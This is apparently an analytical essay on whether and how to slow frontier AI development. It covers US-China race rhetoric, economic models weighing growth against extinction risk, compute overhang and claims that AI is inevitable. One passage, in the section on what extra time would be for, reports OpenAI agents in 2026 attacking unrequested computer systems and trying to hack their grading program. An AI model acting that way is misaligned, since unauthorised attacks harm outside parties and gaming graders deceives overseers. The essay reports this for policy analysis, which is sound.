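A lead measured in months can't be entered directly into Armstrong and colleagues' formula, because nobody knows how many months a given amount of safety requires, but it can be compared with the delays that developers have taken or proposed. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining and OpenAI's pause of just over two weeks both fit within a lead of three to seven months over Chinese developers. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain by slowing down, as quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, is longer than that lead. An American company's domestic rivals are usually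 closer still, so it could lose its place after even a short delay. Anthropic and OpenAI waited despite this risk, so competition evidently leaves room for choices about weeks, though a company acting alone would find it much harder to wait a year.

Followers also depend on leaders more than they do in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the leader's actions don't affect a trailing team's capability. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the output of Anthropic's Claude models, a technique known as distillation, though he attributes much of K3's improvement to its size. To the extent that followers learn this way, they also slow down when the leader does.

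The reward for coming first is also uncertain. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that enter a market late often do better, because they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. They also thought AI might turn out to be a perpetual race with no final prize. So far, being ahead seems to pay. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs developers' requests to hundreds of models, closed models earned 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models there were open-weight, so the advantage may lie more in what customers will pay than in the number of customers.

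### Are the United States and China racing?

The US government has described AI as a race since at least July 2025, when the Trump administration published an AI action plan and announced on its website that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump is undermining his own 'action plan' for AI, experts say* (2025). In his speech that day, President Trump said Americans were in this competition "whether we like it or not" and promised to win it. A year later David Sacks, then his AI adviser, responded to Kimi K3 by arguing that the United States must not slow AI development with excessive regulation, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports.

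Trump repeated the argument on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing. He accepted that there could be guardrails but said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted some safety measures, provided they did not take away the country's edge. The next day, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax".

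China's government rejected the calls for a slowdown that same Monday. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* quotes Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The reporter's question had mentioned the claim, made by Amodei in the same essay, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous for the world. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported Chinese experts' complaint that Washington saw technological progress as a contest with a single winner. The article argued that naming a winner would not make shared risks disappear.

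These two refusals have different reasons. Trump thinks the danger is small. In Grace's game, a player who believes this should build whatever the other side does, so a promise from China would not change his conclusion. China's regulators officially recognise the danger. According to Mint, the country's updated safety framework calls for monitoring whether AI could develop beyond human control. The Chinese government's objection is closer to the problems of trust and exposure that Askell and colleagues describe. A slowdown proposed by companies that also want tighter limits on Chinese developers could leave China permanently behind.

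The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued for years that talk of an AI race can be harmful whether or not the race exists. In 2018 he and the philosopher Stephen Cave distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric, of an actual race and of somebody winning it. The rhetoric alone can make governments fearful and discourage them from discussing safety with rivals. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was sprinting towards superintelligence, and that American policies which assumed it was could help to cause such a sprint.

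The "missile gap" is a well-known precedent. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this claim in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead, but the belief had already helped to justify a larger American build-up, to which the Soviet Union later responded with its own.

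China competes in AI. Its government has identified AI as a source of growth and an important area of competition with the United States. Chinese companies planned in 2025 to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centres in the country's western deserts, according to Fortune (2025). But government planners also warned against disorderly competition and wanted more central coordination. In June 2026 another Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that AI should not "slide into competition and confrontation", as China Daily reported. Such official statements are weak evidence that China is not racing, since a government that was racing would also have reason to make them. But one would also expect chips, investment and ambitious companies in a country that wanted economic growth and had no plan to reach superintelligence first.

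Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore stronger as a rebuttal to the claim that China has left the United States no choice but to hurry than as reassurance about the future. Chinese companies are now only months behind, and leaders in either country could decide that the potential gains justify a race. Even if that race began with a mistaken belief, it would be just as dangerous once both sides had joined.

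The two governments have considered talking. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reported in August 2026 that officials expected to discuss AI before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September, though no date had been announced and Chinese officials had still been asking the month before what was on the agenda. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race*, an opinion piece from a Beijing university, recommends starting with safety standards, ways to communicate in a crisis and shared assessments of risk, none of which would require either country to give up its position. According to Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate*, Amodei thinks a limit on speed would be much harder to agree on, because each side would need strict ways to check on the other, which could take years to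 build. Shared assessments of risk could matter sooner, because in Grace's game a player who comes to believe that building is likely enough to end in disaster has a reason to stop even without trusting the other side.

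## What does going slower cost, and what does it gain?

Slower development delays AI's benefits and gives people more time to prevent its harms. Economists and philosophers have tried to weigh the two with simple models. Depending on the assumptions, the best choice can be anything from stopping AI at once to accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction. Much of the difference comes from what the models assume people value.

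### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones built one of the simplest models. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes the economy grow at a rate g, such as 10% a year, but also brings a probability δ each year that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. The probability of survival is then e^(−δT), and each survivor consumes

c = c₀e^(gT)

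every year from then on, where c₀ is consumption today. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. With 10% growth, the break-even risk is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop immediately. If it is 1%, society should continue until people are rich enough for v to reach 10.

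How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, the gains shrink so fast that wellbeing has a ceiling, which even infinite wealth could not lift. Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1% differ enormously:

| γ | Best number of years to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
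|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, so the results aren't recommendations, but they explain why people who agree about the danger can still disagree about the pace. A poor person, for whom extra consumption matters a great deal, has reason to accept more risk than a rich person.

Medical progress changes how much risk is worth accepting more than wealth does. In a second version of the model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, which then raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

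| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, but cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises it above 25%. This is because extra years of life don't lose their value in this model the way extra consumption does. The economic case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends mostly on medical advances that help people live longer.

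Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would prevent so many future lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because all those future people would live longer too.

That last figure is a reason to be suspicious of the method. As Jones points out, the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, since nobody would be left to recover. The basic model also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to the model, and in August 2025 a correction to the computer code showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

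### Waiting to learn

Society may also go slowly because it doesn't yet know how dangerous a technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

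In the paper's main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, that probability falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. The example also assumes that half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and that the yearly damage in each would be one to five times what it produces. Under these assumptions, it is best to start with the least dangerous sectors and expand gradually. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

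If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because fast growth puts most of the benefit far in the future, where a short delay makes little difference. In sectors where the damage would be small, a better technology should spread faster.

Companies left to themselves switch to a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. Disinformation, for instance, could be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest sector-specific taxes on using the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

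Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however few people use the technology, though they acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would justify trying it in a few sectors. They study adoption, but a frontier model could do harm inside the company that built it, before any customer adopts it. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand in many scenarios. That is a good reason to prefer liability for harms that a court can put right, but a weaker one for a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible or leave no one able to sue.

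### How long should people alive today want to wait?

Nick Bostrom, whose conjecture about the long run supports the arrival claim, has also studied when superintelligence should arrive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He deliberately considers only people who are already alive. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone died at the rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if

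(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that it kills everyone. Any risk below 97% passes this test. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Society can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's model, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, which gives these delays:

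| Yearly reduction in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting a long time makes sense only if the risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If safety work progresses very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it progresses very slowly, people die during the wait while safety improves little.

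The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, putting Carlsmith's rate into Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. That is an overestimate, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best delay would still probably be years rather than months.

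Carlsmith also considers ignoring future generations a glaring moral omission. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the narrow focus as one part of a more complex moral view, worth examining separately. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Even for people alive today, the life-expectancy test has an implication that almost everyone would reject. It would justify killing 97% of them if the rest could live slightly longer than 1,400 years.

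Carlsmith prefers to ask how much risk a year of delay removes. If safe superintelligence would end ordinary death, waiting a year exposes existing people to a 0.75% risk of dying. For civilisation as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of destruction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks researchers could easily achieve this each year for at least a few years if the initial risk is moderately high. But he criticises people who want to wait for something like a proof of safety, because the other dangers continue in the meantime.

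The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the deaths a short delay would cause. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, and that a six-week pause such as Anthropic's postpones the whole benefit by six weeks. About 700,000 people would then die who could have lived. The pause would save as many lives, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.009 percentage points.

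Such a pause would probably do less medical harm than this, because researchers could keep using existing models and new treatments would still need years of clinical trials. Bostrom himself doubts for this reason that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates. But a pause would still harm people who are ill now, and that harm is more certain than the lives a delay would save. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later.

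### What would the extra time be for?

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause. He compares studying their safety to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Those models could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Today's models can do all of this, so researchers can find out when and why they misbehave. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the Internet. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

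Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about timing. Once superintelligence exists but has not been released, researchers can test it directly, instead of studying only its predecessors, and use its abilities in their own work. In one of his scenarios, safety work then reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three to four months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for the five years after that. A starting risk of 20% would fall to about 14% after the first few months and 10% after the next year. Five more years would reduce it only to about 8%, so the best pause lasts about 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and finds that under many assumptions it would even be worth speeding up the earlier stages to reach the period when safety work is most productive.

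These rates are guesses, since nobody has done safety research on a superintelligence. A late pause would also be hard to carry out. The developer would have to recognise when to pause and hold back the most valuable product in its history while rivals caught up.

Amodei's argument is persuasive about experiments on models, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to draft laws, train inspectors and work out how to verify what other countries do with their chips. None of this requires a highly capable model. Amodei also says that society needs more time for public deliberation. A six-month pause might also have moved the whole schedule back by six months, giving the world longer to prepare before the more informative models of 2026 arrived.

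Pausing too early can make a later pause harder. Bostrom warns that people might decide the first one had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. If the public will tolerate only one long delay, it would be better to save it for more dangerous models. But an early pause could create inspectors, rules and habits that make a later one easier. Nobody knows which effect would have been larger if there had been a pause in 2023.

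Amodei's argument could also justify postponing a pause indefinitely, because next year's models will always be more informative about the models that follow. But danger limits how long developers can wait. The best time to slow down is while models are advanced enough to learn from and still safe enough to study, and developers can't be sure when that period will end. Now that AI is speeding up its own development, waiting for more informative models has become riskier. Amodei's reasoning is therefore a stronger argument for slowing down now than for the claim that a pause in 2023 would have been useless.

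The value of the time gained by slowing down also depends on who does the work. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers too scarce and slow to solve a hard problem quickly, so he wants AI models to do much of the research. A slowdown would then have to leave researchers with capable models and plenty of compute, and a complete shutdown would prevent some of the work it was meant to allow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, would instead use the time to make humans more intelligent. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks an international agreement is likely to last.

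### Would unused compute cause a sudden jump?

If a rule limits large training runs while factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, developers become able to do a much larger run. People in this debate call this build-up an overhang. When the rule ends, developers could make several years' gains at once, and society would have less chance to adapt gradually. In an extreme case that Bostrom mentions, a pause might last until a dangerous model could run on ordinary home computers, which would make it almost impossible to control.

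People sometimes conclude from this that a pause would do more harm than good, and sometimes only that it would help less than it seems. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that these are different arguments and that people are often unclear about which they mean.

Suppose a two-year pause stopped only large training runs, and effective compute kept growing 30-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate. Developers would end the pause with 900 times as much effective compute as they had used before it. If they could use all of it at once, they would return to the old trend. The world would have had two years to prepare, but it would then face all the delayed progress in a single step.

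With no new models to sell during a pause, though, companies would probably buy fewer chips and run fewer experiments. If compute doubled and efficiency tripled each year of the pause, effective compute would rise 36-fold in two years, which is about one year of progress at the old pace. The jump would be half as large, and about 11 months of the delay would be permanent.

Even then, the jump might take a while. Methods that work on small models can fail on large ones, so developers would want to train some mid-sized models first, and a rule could require them to. The objection is therefore strongest against a halt that starts and ends suddenly, and much weaker against pacing, under which capability keeps rising and society keeps adapting. Limits on chip production would also shrink the overhang, although they would hurt every other user of the chips.

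### Would careful developers fall behind?

According to Carlsmith, a developer that slows down alone can either use up a lead, slowing only while it remains ahead, or drop out of the race and let others pass. Using up a lead sacrifices little, but today's leads last only months. A developer that drops out can still publish safety research, but it does not remove the danger from those who carry on.

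Slowing everyone down together avoids this problem until somebody cheats. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a secret project with 10% of the leading developers' compute could catch up in a little over two years if those developers had stopped. With 1%, it would need about four and a half years. If the compute needed instead falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated more recently, those times shrink to about 1.3 and 2.6 years. A worldwide slowdown would probably also slow the search for better methods, which would lengthen the catch-up times.

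Carlsmith concludes that controls on compute could hold for at least a few years but doubts they would hold for decades. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to find, but a few researchers improving an algorithm are not. The surveillance needed to be confident that nobody anywhere was doing this would be frightening in itself.

His greatest worry is that an international slowdown would concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve an AI model without building any, just as an aviation authority certifies aircraft made by others. Rivals such as the United States and China have no neutral authority between them. Inspectors would need to see a developer's methods to judge whether its next model was safe, and each government would suspect them of passing those methods to the other side. The rivals could pool their research in a single project, or one country could become strong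 enough to impose the rules on everybody else, but either would put enormous power in a few hands.

A slowdown could also help authoritarian governments if democratic countries gave up their lead. Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this. Permanently losing a free society would also be a catastrophe, and he doesn't think anyone can dismiss it by pointing out that extinction is worse.

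But Carlsmith also thinks that opponents of restraint often avoid the obvious question of what to do if alignment turns out to be so hard that humanity can survive only by slowing down. Someone who rules out slowing down has in effect decided that, in that case, "our plan is to die". This is a strong argument for building the ability to slow down, whatever one thinks about using it today, though it doesn't settle how likely that case is. Carlsmith favours a serious effort to create that ability, alongside technical work on alignment, and accepts that the drawbacks of any particular plan might still outweigh its benefits.

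### Full speed, or different speeds?

The simplest argument for developing AI at full speed is that delay kills people. The American investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he compared to murder. The founders of Mechanize make a similar argument. Bostrom adds that a society that gives priority to the worst off has some reason to hurry, because people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one.

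These arguments cover the benefits of speed but don't address the risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that if the world already has dangerous technology, faster progress across all sectors can lower the total risk, even if it raises the risk in the next few years. Every year at the present level brings another chance of catastrophe, and faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. It also makes people richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), adds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high".

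Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 5, protection against it will arrive in year 7, and each year in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Years exposed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 | 4% |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 2.5 | Year 3.5 | 1 | 2% |
| Everything half as fast | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 8% |
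| Danger one year later, protection one year sooner | Year 6 | Year 6 | 0 | 0% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument would suggest that doubling the speed of everything halves the risk, and that slowing everything down increases it. This holds if the danger builds up over time, as the risk of nuclear war does. If the danger comes from a single step, such as switching on a superintelligence that nobody can control, taking that step sooner doesn't reduce the danger, but taking it later does if people use the time to make it safer. Their argument also concerns faster progress in every sector, whereas recursive self-improvement would speed up AI in particular, so defences that depend on factories, hospitals or parliaments might not keep up. Their point about wealth holds only if societies spend more on safety as they grow richer.

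The last row of the table is an example of differential technological development, a strategy Bostrom has long recommended, in which some technologies are advanced faster than others. For AI, this could mean putting more money into alignment research, computer security and vaccines while slowing the training of the most capable general models. It could also preserve many of the medical benefits. Carlsmith discusses a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre to build "tool AI" for particular purposes and give up, for now, on AI that is general, autonomous and highly capable at once. Carlsmith likes the idea of steering AI this way but suspects that narrow tools would provide less of the benefit than Aguirre hopes.

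Differential development requires people to tell protective research from dangerous research, which can be hard. For example, safety researchers hoping to make AI follow people's intentions helped develop a method of training models on human ratings of their answers. The method made chatbots more helpful and better behaved, but it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which brought far more money into the race to build more capable models.

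## Are claims of inevitability used to justify fast deployment?

Weighing the benefits and drawbacks of delay is worthwhile only if somebody can choose to delay. A developer who believes nobody can delay has no need to weigh them, and critics of the AI industry suspect that this is part of the belief's appeal.

### From forecast to justification

The argument for fast deployment usually starts with "it will happen anyway". If a dangerous technology would arrive without a particular company, that company seems to bear little responsibility for it. The next step is "so it had better be us", which gives the company a duty to take part and, if coming first matters, to hurry. A company that reasons this way thinks it can't affect whether the technology arrives but can greatly affect how safe it is. Those beliefs are consistent, but they let the company deny responsibility for the danger while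 taking credit for the safety. The argument also works only if the company really is more careful than its rivals.

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought George could still be right to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Even someone who thinks George should accept must expect him to work slowly, since the good he can do is to hold the research back. By the same logic, a careful developer has a reason to take part cautiously, and a reason to hurry only if coming first would give it lasting influence over the others.

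People can also help make a forecast come true by acting on it, as with Moore's law. The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money, which seems to prove them right. Similarly, an AI developer that expects its rivals to race will raise more money and release its models sooner. The rivals notice and do the same, so everyone's forecast comes true.

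A developer can sincerely expect a race, and be right to plan for one, while helping to cause it. Depositors in a bank run are in a similar position. If everyone else is withdrawing their money, it makes sense for a depositor to do so too, even though this worsens the run. Governments made bank runs much rarer by insuring deposits, which gave people less reason to panic.

### Zuboff's account of inevitabilism

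Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, uses the word "inevitabilism" for the doctrine that a particular digital future must come and people can only adapt to it. She developed the idea while studying what she calls surveillance capitalism, in which companies collect data on people's behaviour and sell predictions based on it.

Zuboff (2019), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, gives an example from 2009, when the public learned that Google kept search histories indefinitely. Its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said that "search engines including Google do retain this information for some time". Zuboff replies that search engines don't do this of their own accord. Google kept the records because they were valuable, and in her view Schmidt was presenting a business decision as a technical necessity. She adds that it is easy to imagine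 digital technology without surveillance capitalism. She is therefore disputing the form claim, that this way of making money from computers was inevitable, even if their spread was.

In a lecture described in Smith School of Business' *Don't Buy What Surveillance Capitalism Is Selling*, Zuboff went further, saying inevitability rhetoric is "designed to render us helpless and passive". The Google example doesn't prove this claim about motives, since Schmidt may just have been speaking loosely. A review published by LSE (2019) also finds it odd that she rejects determinism while giving ideology such a directing role in her own theory of history.

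Her distinction is useful even without the claim about motives. "AI will transform medicine" is a forecast that may be true whatever any one company does. "The new model will come out in March" describes a company's decision, and the company could delay the release until April.

### How often do AI leaders speak this way?

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to measure such language among the people who run and finance leading AI companies. He listed 19 executives and investors, found 32 essays, opinion pieces and book chapters by them, and selected 14. Seven people wrote these 14 pieces, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Google's Sundar Pichai and the investor Marc Andreessen.

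He then labelled individual sentences. One label marked promises of a much better or even utopian future, and another marked descriptions of technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable engine driving societal progress". Both labels appeared in 10 of the 14 texts. He also scored each text by counting its labels per 1,000 words, giving the central ideas double weight and subtracting opposing statements. For example, six sentences about technology as the engine of progress would add six points to the score of a 2,000-word text.

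The scores varied widely. Andreessen's two texts were one-sided in their praise of technology, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily the other way. The second label also covers people who merely think technology is the main source of progress, so the 71% is not the share of texts that call AI inevitable. Seven prolific writers also can't represent a whole industry. Elon Musk, for example, had published nothing that met the study's criteria.

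In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely reads two of the same essays, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, both from 2024. Barkett finds that both essays present very capable AI as the next stage of history and the writer's own company as indispensable to it. Since the two companies compete and have reasons to sound different, Barkett infers that their similar positions in the industry shape what their leaders write. But two essays are little evidence for this, and Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressures may also have played a part.

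Pérez-Urbina places Amodei's essay among those that temper their optimism, partly by challenging the idea that technology inevitably brings progress. The two readings are compatible, because an author can take the arrival of powerful AI for granted and still think that people must work for a good result. Readers of such an essay may debate how to use AI well without asking how fast it should arrive.

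Neither study measured how audiences responded. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) comes closer by examining about 15 hours of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. At the third hearing, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Leach argues that senators adopted this thinking from industry witnesses. But Senator Cory Booker had used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, so he didn't get it from Dally's testimony.

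Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, dismissed the idea of a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen". He was predicting an outcome that he could influence more than most people. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to have a licence, so Leach goes too far in concluding that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI.

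Altman also argued for early deployment at the hearings. He told the senators that OpenAI released its models gradually to give people "time to come to grips with this technology", and contrasted this with building "a super powerful AI system in secret" and releasing it all at once. If such a system is coming anyway, gradual release is the better of the two, since society can adapt and find faults while the models are still fairly weak. But as Leach points out, Altman left out other choices, such as building the models more slowly.

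### Why the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic joined the race

Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a message that Altman sent to Musk on 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". "If it's going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and staff would be paid as they would be at a start-up.

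Musk had similar fears about DeepMind, Google's AI company. In 2016 he wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, hoped that OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards humanity winning, according to a message in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*.

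The 2015 email is some evidence that Altman believed his forecast, since he made it in private and had no AI product to sell. However, he was also using the forecast to pitch a project to a very rich man.

OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from winning, but their plan added to the competition. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a rival chatbot about ten weeks later. Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. By then, people who worried about a single powerful developer had founded three more AI companies. Google already had the money and many of the best researchers, so it might have advanced just as far without these companies, but it would have had less reason to hurry.

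Amodei gives a different reason for founding Anthropic. He wanted a careful company to start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. He encourages this partly by asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

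This argument requires only that several companies would build AI with or without Anthropic, not that AI is inevitable. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic therefore makes the world safer only if the good practices it spreads reduce risk more than the added speed increases it, and both effects are hard to measure.

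### Amodei's statements in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping AI or even slowing it substantially "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the basic recipe for powerful AI is simple and that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought democracies could moderate the pace only slightly, by denying their rivals advanced chips and using the resulting lead to build more carefully.

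In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi takes this as confirmation that Anthropic is committed to racing. He also quotes Harlan Stewart, who complains that AI companies reverse the burden of proof by demanding definitive evidence that a project will destroy the world before they change course.

By September, Amodei had decided that developers must slow down, because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's swarm of agents had attacked outside computer systems. Both are reasons to think that AI has become more dangerous, but neither directly removed his main objection in January, which was that slowing down would not work because others would carry on. These developments may have made other people more willing to cooperate, and the leaders of several rival companies did broadly agree with him. Those leaders may also have been more open to the idea in January than he realised.

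In the January essay, Amodei calls the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow AI could also be self-fulfilling, especially when the head of a frontier developer expresses it. If he thinks a slowdown is impossible, he has little reason to propose one, and his rivals have little reason to prepare for one.

### China and the 2025 campaign against state AI laws

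In the United States, people often combine the claim that AI is inevitable with an appeal to national rivalry. They argue that China will build advanced AI whatever Americans do, so American rules can only affect who leads. Leach finds it contradictory that companies describe AI as inevitable and also as so fragile that regulation could stifle it. But a person can consistently believe that AI is certain to arrive and that America's lead is fragile.

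The argument that regulation would help China was prominent in the 2025 campaign to stop states from regulating AI. In March, OpenAI asked the federal government to shield developers from burdensome state laws, which it said could benefit China. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China catch up. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Trump revived the idea in November, also citing China, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

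There is a reasonable case for one national standard. State legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, and complying with many different laws is costly, particularly for small companies. But the argument about China works only if state laws would slow the development of the most capable models enough to matter. Many of the laws dealt with faked images of real people or software used in decisions about jobs and housing. A ban on faked political advertisements, for example, need not slow a developer's training of its next model.

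### Do warnings serve the companies that give them?

Critics also accuse companies of the opposite, exaggerating the dangers of AI for their own benefit. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that talk of a fixed future is common on several sides. People worried about human extinction use it to argue for central control, accelerationists use it to reject regulation, and some critics of the industry conclude from it that reform is futile.

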